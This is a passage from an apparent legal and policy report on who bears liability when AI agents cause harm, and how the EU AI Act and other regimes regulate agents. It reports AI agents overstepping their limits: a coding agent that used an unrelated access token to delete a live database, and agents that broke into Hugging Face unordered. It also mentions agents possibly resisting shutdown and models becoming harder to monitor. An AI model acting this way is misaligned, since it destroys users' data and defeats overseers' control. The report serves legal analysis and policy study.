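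The customer's remaining option is to claim against A's company, whose terms probably put the risk on the user. Consumer law limits such terms. In Britain, for example, a business that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill and cannot contract out of that duty.

Courts have struggled to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange let a trading program sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and the Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract. The judges looked at what the human programmer knew when writing the program, because the program could only follow its instructions. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the instruction that produced a particular purchase.

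None of this helps the hotel, which has no contract with anyone involved.

### Agency law by analogy

When a human agent makes a deal, the principal has to honour it if the agent had authority to make it, if the principal led outsiders to reasonably believe the agent did, or if the principal later accepts (ratifies) it. Courts could apply the same rules to AI agents by analogy. B had no authority to buy a seat for 18 December, but the customer would ratify the purchase by taking the flight.

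Under this analogy, A may also have lacked the authority to hand the job to B. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that a human agent can normally appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if the agent reasonably believes that the principal consents. A customer who has never heard of B has arguably not consented.

The analogy could make things worse for the hotel, because the less control a principal has over an agent, the less likely it is to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. American agency law partly addresses this problem by also holding principals liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent, which amounts to a negligence claim.

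### Negligence

The hotel could argue that a reasonable company would have stopped A from entering other businesses' systems. A's company would probably reply that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reply should fail because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. Published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable. *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (Monroy) similarly expects jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability test suits such unpredictable systems.

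If the company did everything reasonable and the agent still broke in, the hotel bears the loss, because negligence law compensates victims only for harm caused by carelessness. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

The customer with the wrong ticket faces another obstacle because British and American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses and usually expect the parties to rely on their contracts. Exceptions include claims over careless statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

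### Product liability

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Several provisions matter for agents:

- A court assessing whether a product is defective has to consider its ability to keep learning after sale.
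- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates it controls.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.
- The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability by contract.

The directive would still not cover either victim's loss. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally, but the customer's loss is purely financial and the hotel is a business. If agent A had deleted the family photographs on a stranger's laptop, the stranger could claim the cost of recovering them.

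AI agents can realistically damage business data. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that ran into a credential problem in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small car rental software company. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume holding the company's live database. A European company with the same loss would have to rely on contract or negligence.

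The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled.

### Vicarious liability

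Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, however careful the employer was. This would help the hotel, which would not have to argue about what precautions A's company should have taken. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by a person. The company would be liable if one of its engineers carelessly gave the agent too much access, but if everyone was careful, there may be no wrong to hold the company vicariously liable for.

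*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. For instance, the main American hacking statute requires intent.

A legislature could close this gap by treating an agent's act as if an employee had done it, but it would then have to decide who counts as the employer. A's company is a better choice than the customer, who wanted a £200 ticket and has no way to prevent a £20,000 accident. The rule would change less for the wrong ticket, because that loss is financial and the contracts would probably still decide who bears it.

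### Recent cases and statutes

The best-known American case about delegating decisions to AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024 the court let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting or advancing applicants to it. The "agent" in that ruling is the company, not its software. A vendor can therefore face a discrimination claim even though its customers do the hiring.

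No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under Californian law go ahead (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed a class action that could cover millions of applicants and asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people suing over age discrimination. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The judge will hear the motion about the age group on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

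Some legislatures have barred defendants from blaming the AI. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't make anyone liable by itself, and A's company could still argue that the break-in was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

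A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A court might also reject that defence from a deployer whose terms tell customers to check every booking, though the German ruling concerned published statements, not purchases.

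The attack on Hugging Face has led to the first big test of liability for harm to third parties. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The state wants court orders, penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits, so even a complete victory might not compensate Hugging Face for its costs.

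American politicians disagree about whether existing law is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers liability to new rules, Stanciuc reports. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. This would solve the hotel's problem only if the hotel could identify whose agent was involved.

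### Kolt's argument

Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that these disputes are a new version of an old problem. The article isn't about whether agency law applies directly to AI. It uses agency law, and the economics of delegation, to explain why agents are hard to govern:

1. AI agents create the classic problems of delegation, which concern information, discretion and loyalty.
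2. People control human agents with incentives, monitoring and enforcement.
3. These tools work less well on AI agents.
4. Governing AI agents therefore requires new technical and legal infrastructure.

**Problems of delegation.** A customer can't easily tell beforehand whether an AI booking agent is competent, or afterwards whether it found the best fare. The customer's instructions also leave gaps. Kolt gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, but not told which products, customers or methods are acceptable. Loyalty is also a concern because profit-seeking companies build the agents. The law forbids a human agent from taking a secret benefit from a transaction, but an AI booking agent might favour airlines that pay its developer.

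The loyalty problem arises even if software has no interests of its own, because in the booking example the conflict is between the customer and the developer. It therefore doesn't depend on self-interest in current agents, for which Kolt accepts that the evidence is limited, though growing. Consumer law already deals with companies that exploit their customers, so the problem is more familiar than the comparison with a disloyal employee suggests. It is still a real problem, and Warner's bill would address it with a separate duty.

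**Incentives.** A commission or the threat of a fine can motivate a human agent, but AI agents don't necessarily respond to money. Kolt adds that giving an agent interests of its own could create the conflicts that agency law tries to prevent. Incentives also don't prevent the many failures that come from a lack of competence, such as misunderstanding which Friday a customer meant.

The most serious objection to this argument is that incentives may work quite well if they are aimed at companies instead of agents. A corporation has no feelings either, but fines work on it because its managers care about profits. Developers can also retrain a model after a costly mistake and correct every copy at once, which no employer can do with its staff. Kolt's own proposal to impose liability on developers, deployers and users depends on incentives working on the people and companies behind an agent.

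Agents may act too fast, in too many places and too strangely for people to monitor. Kolt cites three law professors on the basic difficulty of having humans check systems meant to outperform them. Using AI agents as monitors helps with speed and scale, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor.

On the other hand, as Kolt acknowledges, software can record everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with employees. These advantages probably outweigh the disadvantages for routine purchases, because ordinary code can compare each payment with a signed limit. They are less reassuring for long, open-ended tasks, especially as models write down less of their reasoning.

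**Enforcement.** A principal can dismiss a human agent, sue them or damage their reputation. An AI agent has no savings to lose and no fear of prison, and shutting it down may be expensive if a business depends on it. Kolt also raises the possibility that agents will resist being shut down.

Withdrawing an agent's credentials can be faster than dismissing an employee, who may have a notice period and a right of appeal. Revocation prevents further harm, but a person or a company still has to pay for the harm already done.

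Kolt concludes that agents should serve interests beyond those of their users, that outsiders need more visibility into agents, and that the law should allocate liability among the parties. Under the proposed test, liability depends on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it.

The two halves of this test can point to different defendants. A start-up that carelessly connected agent A to the web may have been best placed to prevent the break-in, while the model's developer has the money. Making the developer pay would compensate the hotel but give the start-up less reason to be careful, unless the developer could recover the money from it. Kolt also warns that if specialised agents have to meet a higher standard of care than general ones, rich developers may avoid building them and leave the work to smaller companies that do it less safely.

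### When a precaution pays

Liability makes agents safer only if it gives someone a financial reason to take precautions. Economists usually analyse this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the damages it is expected to save. If a deployer has to pay for whatever harm its agent causes, it gains from a precaution only if:

B < q × (p₀ − p₁) × min(L, A)

The precaution costs B and reduces the probability of harm from p₀ to p₁. If harm occurs, the loss is L, and q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the deployer and makes the deployer pay. The deployer has assets A, so it can pay at most min(L, A), the smaller of L and A.

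Suppose that separating an agent from other businesses' systems costs $40,000 and reduces the chance of a $2 million accident from 5% to 1%. The separation is worth doing because it prevents $80,000 of expected harm. Whether the deployer does it depends on how likely the deployer is to be held liable for an accident and how much it would have to pay.

| Chance of being traced | Deployer's assets | Expected saving for the deployer | Does a $40,000 precaution pay? |
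|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million or more | $80,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $2 million or more | $32,000 | No |
| 100% | $500,000 | $20,000 | No |
| 40% | $500,000 | $8,000 | No |

For the deployer with ample assets, the precaution becomes worth taking once q, the chance of being traced, exceeds 50%. By raising q, identifiers, canaries and logs can change what a deployer does before anything goes wrong, as well as help with investigations afterwards. They don't have to be perfect, since raising q from 40% to 60% would be enough here.

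Better tracing does nothing about a lack of assets. A deployer with $500,000 would skip the precaution even if victims could always trace the harm to it. Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer charges less to customers who take the precaution. With $2 million of cover, and if victims can always trace the harm, the precaution would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $80,000, so the insurer could easily offer a discount of more than $40,000. If the insurer can't check whether the deployer took the precaution, it has no basis for a discount, so insurance pays the victims without making the agent safer.

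A deployer that is hard to trace and short of money needs both better tracing and insurance. Better tracing alone would raise its saving from $8,000 to $20,000, and insurance alone would raise it to at most $32,000. Neither saving would justify spending $40,000.

Courts could also multiply damages to make up for the cases that go untraced. If 40% of cases are traced (q = 40%), they would award $5 million for a $2 million loss. This would help little if the deployer couldn't pay $5 million.

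The calculation is simplified. Under a negligence rule, a careful deployer would also escape liability for the remaining 1% risk, so at q = 40% it would save 0.4 × 5% × $2 million, or $40,000. Companies also care about their reputations, and few know the probabilities this precisely.

### What insurers are doing

Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI, while a few specialists sell cover for it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to apply them at the time.

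Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from AI errors through a start-up called Armilla. AIUC, another start-up, combines insurance with an audit standard for agents. An insurer that audits its customers can reward them for taking precautions.

Insurers worry most that many agents could fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims and will rarely see fewer than 70 or more than 130. But if all 10,000 use the same model and an update makes it delete files, the insurer could face thousands of claims in a week. Compulsory insurance would need to address this, such as by capping cover and having the government pay for losses above the cap. Otherwise insurers might refuse to sell the policies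 the law required people to buy.

Blycha and colleagues expect that under strict liability, the scale of the risk will discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure it. For some uses, that might be the right result, because an activity whose risks nobody will insure at an affordable price may cost more than it is worth.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a specified standard. Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Texas has a more limited version for AI. A company that substantially follows NIST's framework for managing AI risks has a defence under the state's AI statute. Only the attorney general can enforce that statute, so the defence doesn't protect against private lawsuits.

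Supporters argue that companies will invest more readily in precautions if they know which ones count. Knowing this is most valuable to small deployers, which can't afford to find out in court what "reasonable care" means for an agent.

However, a safe harbour can also discourage precautions the standard leaves out. Suppose a standard costs $10,000 to meet and reduces the chance of the $2 million accident from 5% to 4%. A deployer that meets it is protected from liability, so it would gain nothing from spending another $30,000 to reduce the chance to 1%, although this would prevent $60,000 of expected harm. The victims of the remaining accidents would also go unpaid. Standards for agents are likely to go out of date quickly, which makes this problem worse.

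Under a weaker version, courts would presume that a compliant company took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature could also require the company to carry insurance, so that victims get paid even when the defence succeeds.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead that developers design agents to refuse seriously illegal actions, even when a principal orders them. A merely loyal agent could become what they call an "AI henchman", willing to commit crimes for its principal without the fear of punishment that restrains human accomplices. The law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights, and humans would still bear the consequences of a violation. They consider this approach most urgent for agents that exercise government power.

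This approach could help fill the gap Weil describes. A court could ask whether the break-in at the hotel would have been illegal for a human and, if so, hold A's company responsible without first finding a person who intended it. The approach would not cover the wrong ticket, because buying a seat for 18 December breaks no law.

Human lawyers often disagree about what the law requires, and an agent working across borders may face conflicting rules. An agent that refused to do anything possibly illegal would be useless, but one that accepted any plausible legal excuse would give little protection. O'Keefe and colleagues limit the problem by starting with a core of important laws, such as those against serious crimes. A deeper objection is that some laws are unjust, and officials who disobey them have sometimes protected people. An agent that also refused unlawful orders from officials would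 give people some protection, but not from orders that were lawful and wrong.

All of this depends on whether developers can make the refusals reliable. That is far from certain, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

### Legal personhood

A more radical proposal is to make agents legal persons, as companies are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

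Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have since argued on safety grounds that AI systems with goals of their own would have more reason to cooperate with people if they could own property, make contracts and sue. An agent with property could also lose it, which answers Kolt's point that fines don't affect agents. But a fine would affect the agent only if it valued what it owned, and Oliver's objection to building agents with interests of their own still applies.

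Legal personhood for agents could leave victims with less compensation than the present system does. If an agent with $10,000 were solely liable for its actions, it could lose at most $10,000 from a $2 million accident. Reducing the chance of that accident by four percentage points would save it only $400 on average. A company could exploit this by giving its riskiest work to agents with almost no money. Legislators could require each agent to hold enough capital or insurance, but they could impose the same requirement on the company that runs it without creating a new kind of legal person.

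Some American states have already closed off the option. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024.

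## Regulatory duties on those who build and deploy agents

The hotel can sue only after agent A has deleted its reservations. A regulatory duty applies earlier, requiring a company to take a precaution such as testing an agent or making sure someone can stop it. A public authority can punish a company that skips the precaution even if no harm follows, just as a driver can be fined for speeding without hitting anyone. Any fine the company pays goes to the state, so the hotel would still need one of the private claims to recover its £20,000.

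The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation has the advantage over liability when those who cause harm could not pay for it or would often escape a lawsuit. The advantage shifts to liability when companies know more than officials about the risks and how to reduce them. With agents, both conditions can hold at once. A start-up with $500,000 has too little reason to prevent a $2 million accident, but officials may not know which precaution would have kept agent A out of the hotel's system.

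A legislature also has to choose who owes the duty. The model's developer can fix a fault once for every customer, while the deployer knows which tools the agent has. A business in a regulated sector, such as a bank, knows what harm a mistake would do and already answers to a supervisor. But rules for banks don't cover a travel company's software.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on large developers. *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the EU AI Act by Kolt and the policy researchers Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati, warns that this focus could miss highly capable agents from smaller companies. The EU AI Act instead divides duties among model developers, the companies that build systems on their models, and deployers.

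### Classification by intended purpose

The EU AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them, though it calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". In *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky's warning that the Act's definition may not capture what agents do autonomously. But the definition of an AI system mentions both autonomy and outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", so most agents probably fall within it.

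It is harder to say which duties apply. The Act bans some practices, including harmful manipulation, but most of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as employment, education and the administration of justice.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches nine types of agent with the laws that apply to them. Most of the agents share the same basic design, but the duties of those who build and deploy them differ because of where the agents are used, what they do and whose rights they affect.

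| What a company uses its agent for | High-risk? | Main EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Booking staff travel | No | Few under the AI Act; data protection law |
| Answering customers and issuing refunds | Usually not | Telling customers that they are dealing with AI; data protection law |
| Writing and deploying code | Usually not | Cybersecurity law, if the code goes into products |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Risk management, logs, human oversight and accuracy; data protection limits on automated decisions |
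| Judging who can have a loan | Yes | The same, plus an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights |

Classification by intended purpose suits a general-purpose agent badly because a single agent could do all five jobs. Its provider could try to avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning hiring or loans. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would make this harder. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, they treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

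The draft closes a loophole, but it could also make an assistant high-risk for a customer who only uses it to book flights. Even narrower systems can be hard to classify. In a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI, though they were working from a draft of the Act.

### Who counts as the provider

The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Suppose a small travel agency subscribes to a general-purpose assistant whose supplier has excluded hiring as a use. The agency connects the assistant to an airline's booking service and remains a deployer. It then connects the assistant to a folder of job applications and asks it to rank them. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry body, gives a similar example in which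 a document summariser becomes a hiring tool.

By changing the assistant's intended purpose, the agency has become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include risk management, technical documentation and registration in an EU database. Amendments adopted in 2026 require the original supplier to help by sharing documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that the assistant must not be turned into a high-risk system, so the exclusion that made the agency a provider can also deprive it of this help.

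An agent can also change without anyone connecting a new tool, for instance as its memory grows. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the provider planned for in the original assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent can do outside its own software, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

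Companies that maintain an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers. For them, the Act relies mainly on contracts with the agent's provider.

### Duties on model providers

Providers of general-purpose models have to document them and give the companies that build on them the information they need to comply. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models, based partly on their autonomy and use of tools.

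A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Providers that sign it have to assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice must test a model both by asking it questions and by running it with the tools and software that would make it an agent. They must also assign responsibility within the company for each part of managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this requirement in detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the 24 signatories, while Meta has refused to sign.

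The Code mentions safeguards designed for agents, such as ways to identify them and protocols for their communication, but leaves each provider to decide whether they are suitable. It also recognises that interactions between agents may cause harm even when no single model's output is harmful. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that the Code gives no guidance on preventing such harm and does not settle whether model providers are responsible for it.

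They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility for misuse. Model providers must address misuse, while the companies that build agents have only general cybersecurity duties. The Act's list of attacks does not name prompt injection, but it includes inputs designed to make a model err. A court could read that category broadly enough to cover hidden instructions on a web page.

### Human oversight

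Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and press a "stop" button that halts the system "in a safe state". *Regulating AI Agents* argues that this assumes people can follow an agent's work as it happens, and that a safe state exists. If the travel agency's assistant has already emailed 400 rejections, stopping it won't withdraw them.

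Deployers have lighter duties. They must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend it if serious risks appear. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that they do not have to implement the provider's oversight measures. That conclusion may be too strong, because a provider could write those measures into the instructions. According to the paper, however, it is doubtful that the general duty to follow instructions covers complex oversight arrangements.

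The Act's accuracy requirement has a similar problem, because it presupposes a right answer. An agent that divides limited housing aid among applicants has to balance speed, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The Act's requirement of robustness against errors and faults suits agents better, since a tester can check whether an agent stays within its limits when a tool fails.

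### When the duties start

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure to users; fines for model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

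Missing technical standards were one reason for the later dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The standards matter because companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* states that following the Code of Practice has the same effect, but the Parliament's briefing says that only the standards create this presumption.

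### Monitoring, self-assessment and staff

Most providers assess their own compliance, and no authority has to approve an agent before it goes on sale. Most members of the committee that writes the standards also come from industry. *Regulating AI Agents* accepts that this is familiar in EU product law but considers it riskier for agents, because existing standards don't reflect how agents work and companies have wide discretion to interpret them.

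Providers also do much of their reporting before release, so the information may become outdated once customers connect new tools. The paper therefore calls for continuing visibility into how agents behave in use.

Supervision is also divided. If OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, the EU's AI Office generally supervises both, but if a start-up builds an agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. If something then goes wrong, each authority may hold only part of the evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026.

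The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also promote the use of AI. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 200 people implementing the Act, including 100 on AI safety. METR, which mainly evaluates the risks of agents, had 30 staff for that work alone. Pay makes recruitment harder:

| Employer | Base pay for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 |
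| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe | $241,000–$422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

The AI Office cannot match the companies, but its gap with the British institute is harder to excuse because both are public bodies. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans for getting computing power are unclear.

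Even so, the AI Office can ask questions after a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. This is a modest start on the follow-up that *Regulating AI Agents* found lacking, but the Commission still depends on the companies to answer accurately. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify such answers itself.

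### Singapore and China

Singapore has chosen guidance over new law. IMDA's framework of January 2026 advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It is more specific than the EU Act about individual actions, and suggests requiring human approval for steps such as making payments or permanently deleting data. The framework is voluntary, but existing law still applies to whatever a company's agent does.

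Apart from its work on agent identity, China has had binding rules on generative AI services since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer these services to the public in China, but not to systems that a company only uses internally. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must have a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

These rules mostly concern content, so they suit a chatbot better than an agent that changes a hotel's reservations. But under one of them, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must respond, for example by restricting or ending the user's access, and must keep records and report the matter. The provider of a public agent would have to do this if it found someone using the agent to send scam emails. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a provider's duties mostly concern the system as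 a whole.

### Australia's change of course

In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) stated that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The Medicare breach changed the government's approach. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach and released them without the review's findings.

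*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Australian government will create a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. The review itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

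According to EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026), Australia's proposed AI regulator could penalise developers of the most advanced AI who want to operate in the country. OpenAI would have a reason to comply because it has Australian customers, but a foreign developer with no business there could cause the same breach and have little to lose. The proposal is not yet law, and EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned on 20 November.

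### What trading rules already require

Rules for automated share trading are older and much more concrete. The EU directive known as MiFID II has applied since January 2018. It covers trading in which a computer algorithm decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that trades for an investment firm fits this description, although legislators agreed the text in 2014, long before such agents existed. Under the directive and its detailed rules, the firm must:

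- tell its supervisor that it trades this way
- block orders that exceed set limits on price or size before they reach the exchange
- be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once
- monitor its trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem

Exchanges must also be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm generated each order, and who initiated it. For share orders, the law already requires much of the information that agent identifiers are meant to provide.

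Such rules don't guarantee good controls. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. US regulators had adopted a rule in 2010 that required brokers to have controls against such errors, and Knight later paid $12 million for breaking it.

The approach may also be hard to copy. Share orders have a standard format and pass through a limited number of supervised exchanges, while an agent's emails and bookings go to millions of businesses. The EU rules bind investment firms and exchanges, so they generally don't apply to a private investor whose agent places orders through a broker's app.

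| Rules | Binding? | Who has to comply | Individual actions or only systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Model providers, system providers and deployers, including foreign ones whose systems' output is used in the EU | Mostly models and systems |
| Singapore's framework | No | Nobody; it advises organisations that use agents | Both, as advice |
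| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Companies that offer services to the public | Mostly services and content; also users' illegal activity |
| EU trading rules | Yes | Investment firms and exchanges | Both, down to each order |
| Australia's plans | Not yet | Probably developers of the most advanced AI | Incidents, if the reporting duty goes ahead |

### Whether agents need a law of their own

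Existing law covers much of what agents do. A company whose agent rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law*, a law firm's guide, finds no dedicated EU framework for agents but describes several overlapping laws that apply to them. In the working paper *Governing AI Agents* (2026), Mohanty, the lead writer of India's AI governance guidelines, also expects existing rules to handle many of the risks. The paper proposes voluntary commitments with independent verification for leading AI companies and major deployers.

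A law for agents would also have to define them, and companies could design products to fall just outside the definition. Detailed rules may go out of date quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, legislators added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and the EU amended the high-risk rules before they began to apply.

The argument for new law is that existing duties apply to products and their providers, while agents pass work from one company to another. Suppose the high-risk duties applied to the Lisbon booking. The companies behind agents A, B and C could each test their agent, keep logs and provide a stop button, though stopping A would not stop B. The customer could still get a ticket for 18 December, because none of those duties clearly covers the handoff in which A left out the date.

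*Regulating AI Agents* calls this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant sees or answers for the whole risk. It recommends pooling information at the AI Office and paying more attention to the tools and permissions agents receive. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for technical standards and official guidance that explicitly cover agents. Both would help companies that already have duties under the Act, but neither could impose new ones on a toolmaker or the provider of an agent that isn't high-risk.

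A narrow rule could require anyone who passes a task to another company's agent to pass on the user's limits and any later instruction to stop. Warner's bill would require the user's permission for such a handoff. Like the trading rules, the narrow rule could describe an activity instead of a technology, and apply to any software that passes on someone's authority. The rule would be hard to enforce at first, because many of the technical standards for carrying a user's limits from one company to another are still drafts.

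## How fast agents are spreading, and how well anyone can tell

A rule about handoffs between agents is more urgent if such handoffs are common, but nobody knows how common they are. People who discuss the pace of "proliferation" usually mean one of four quantities, and each can rise without the others.

| Quantity | How it could rise alone |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | A company splits one agent's job among ten sub-agents |
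| Share of economic and online activity | Customers let the same agents make more of their purchases |
| Length and difficulty of unsupervised tasks | A new model finishes work that its predecessor had to hand back |
| Dispersal of control | Users move their agents from a vendor's service to their own computers |

### One agent or a million

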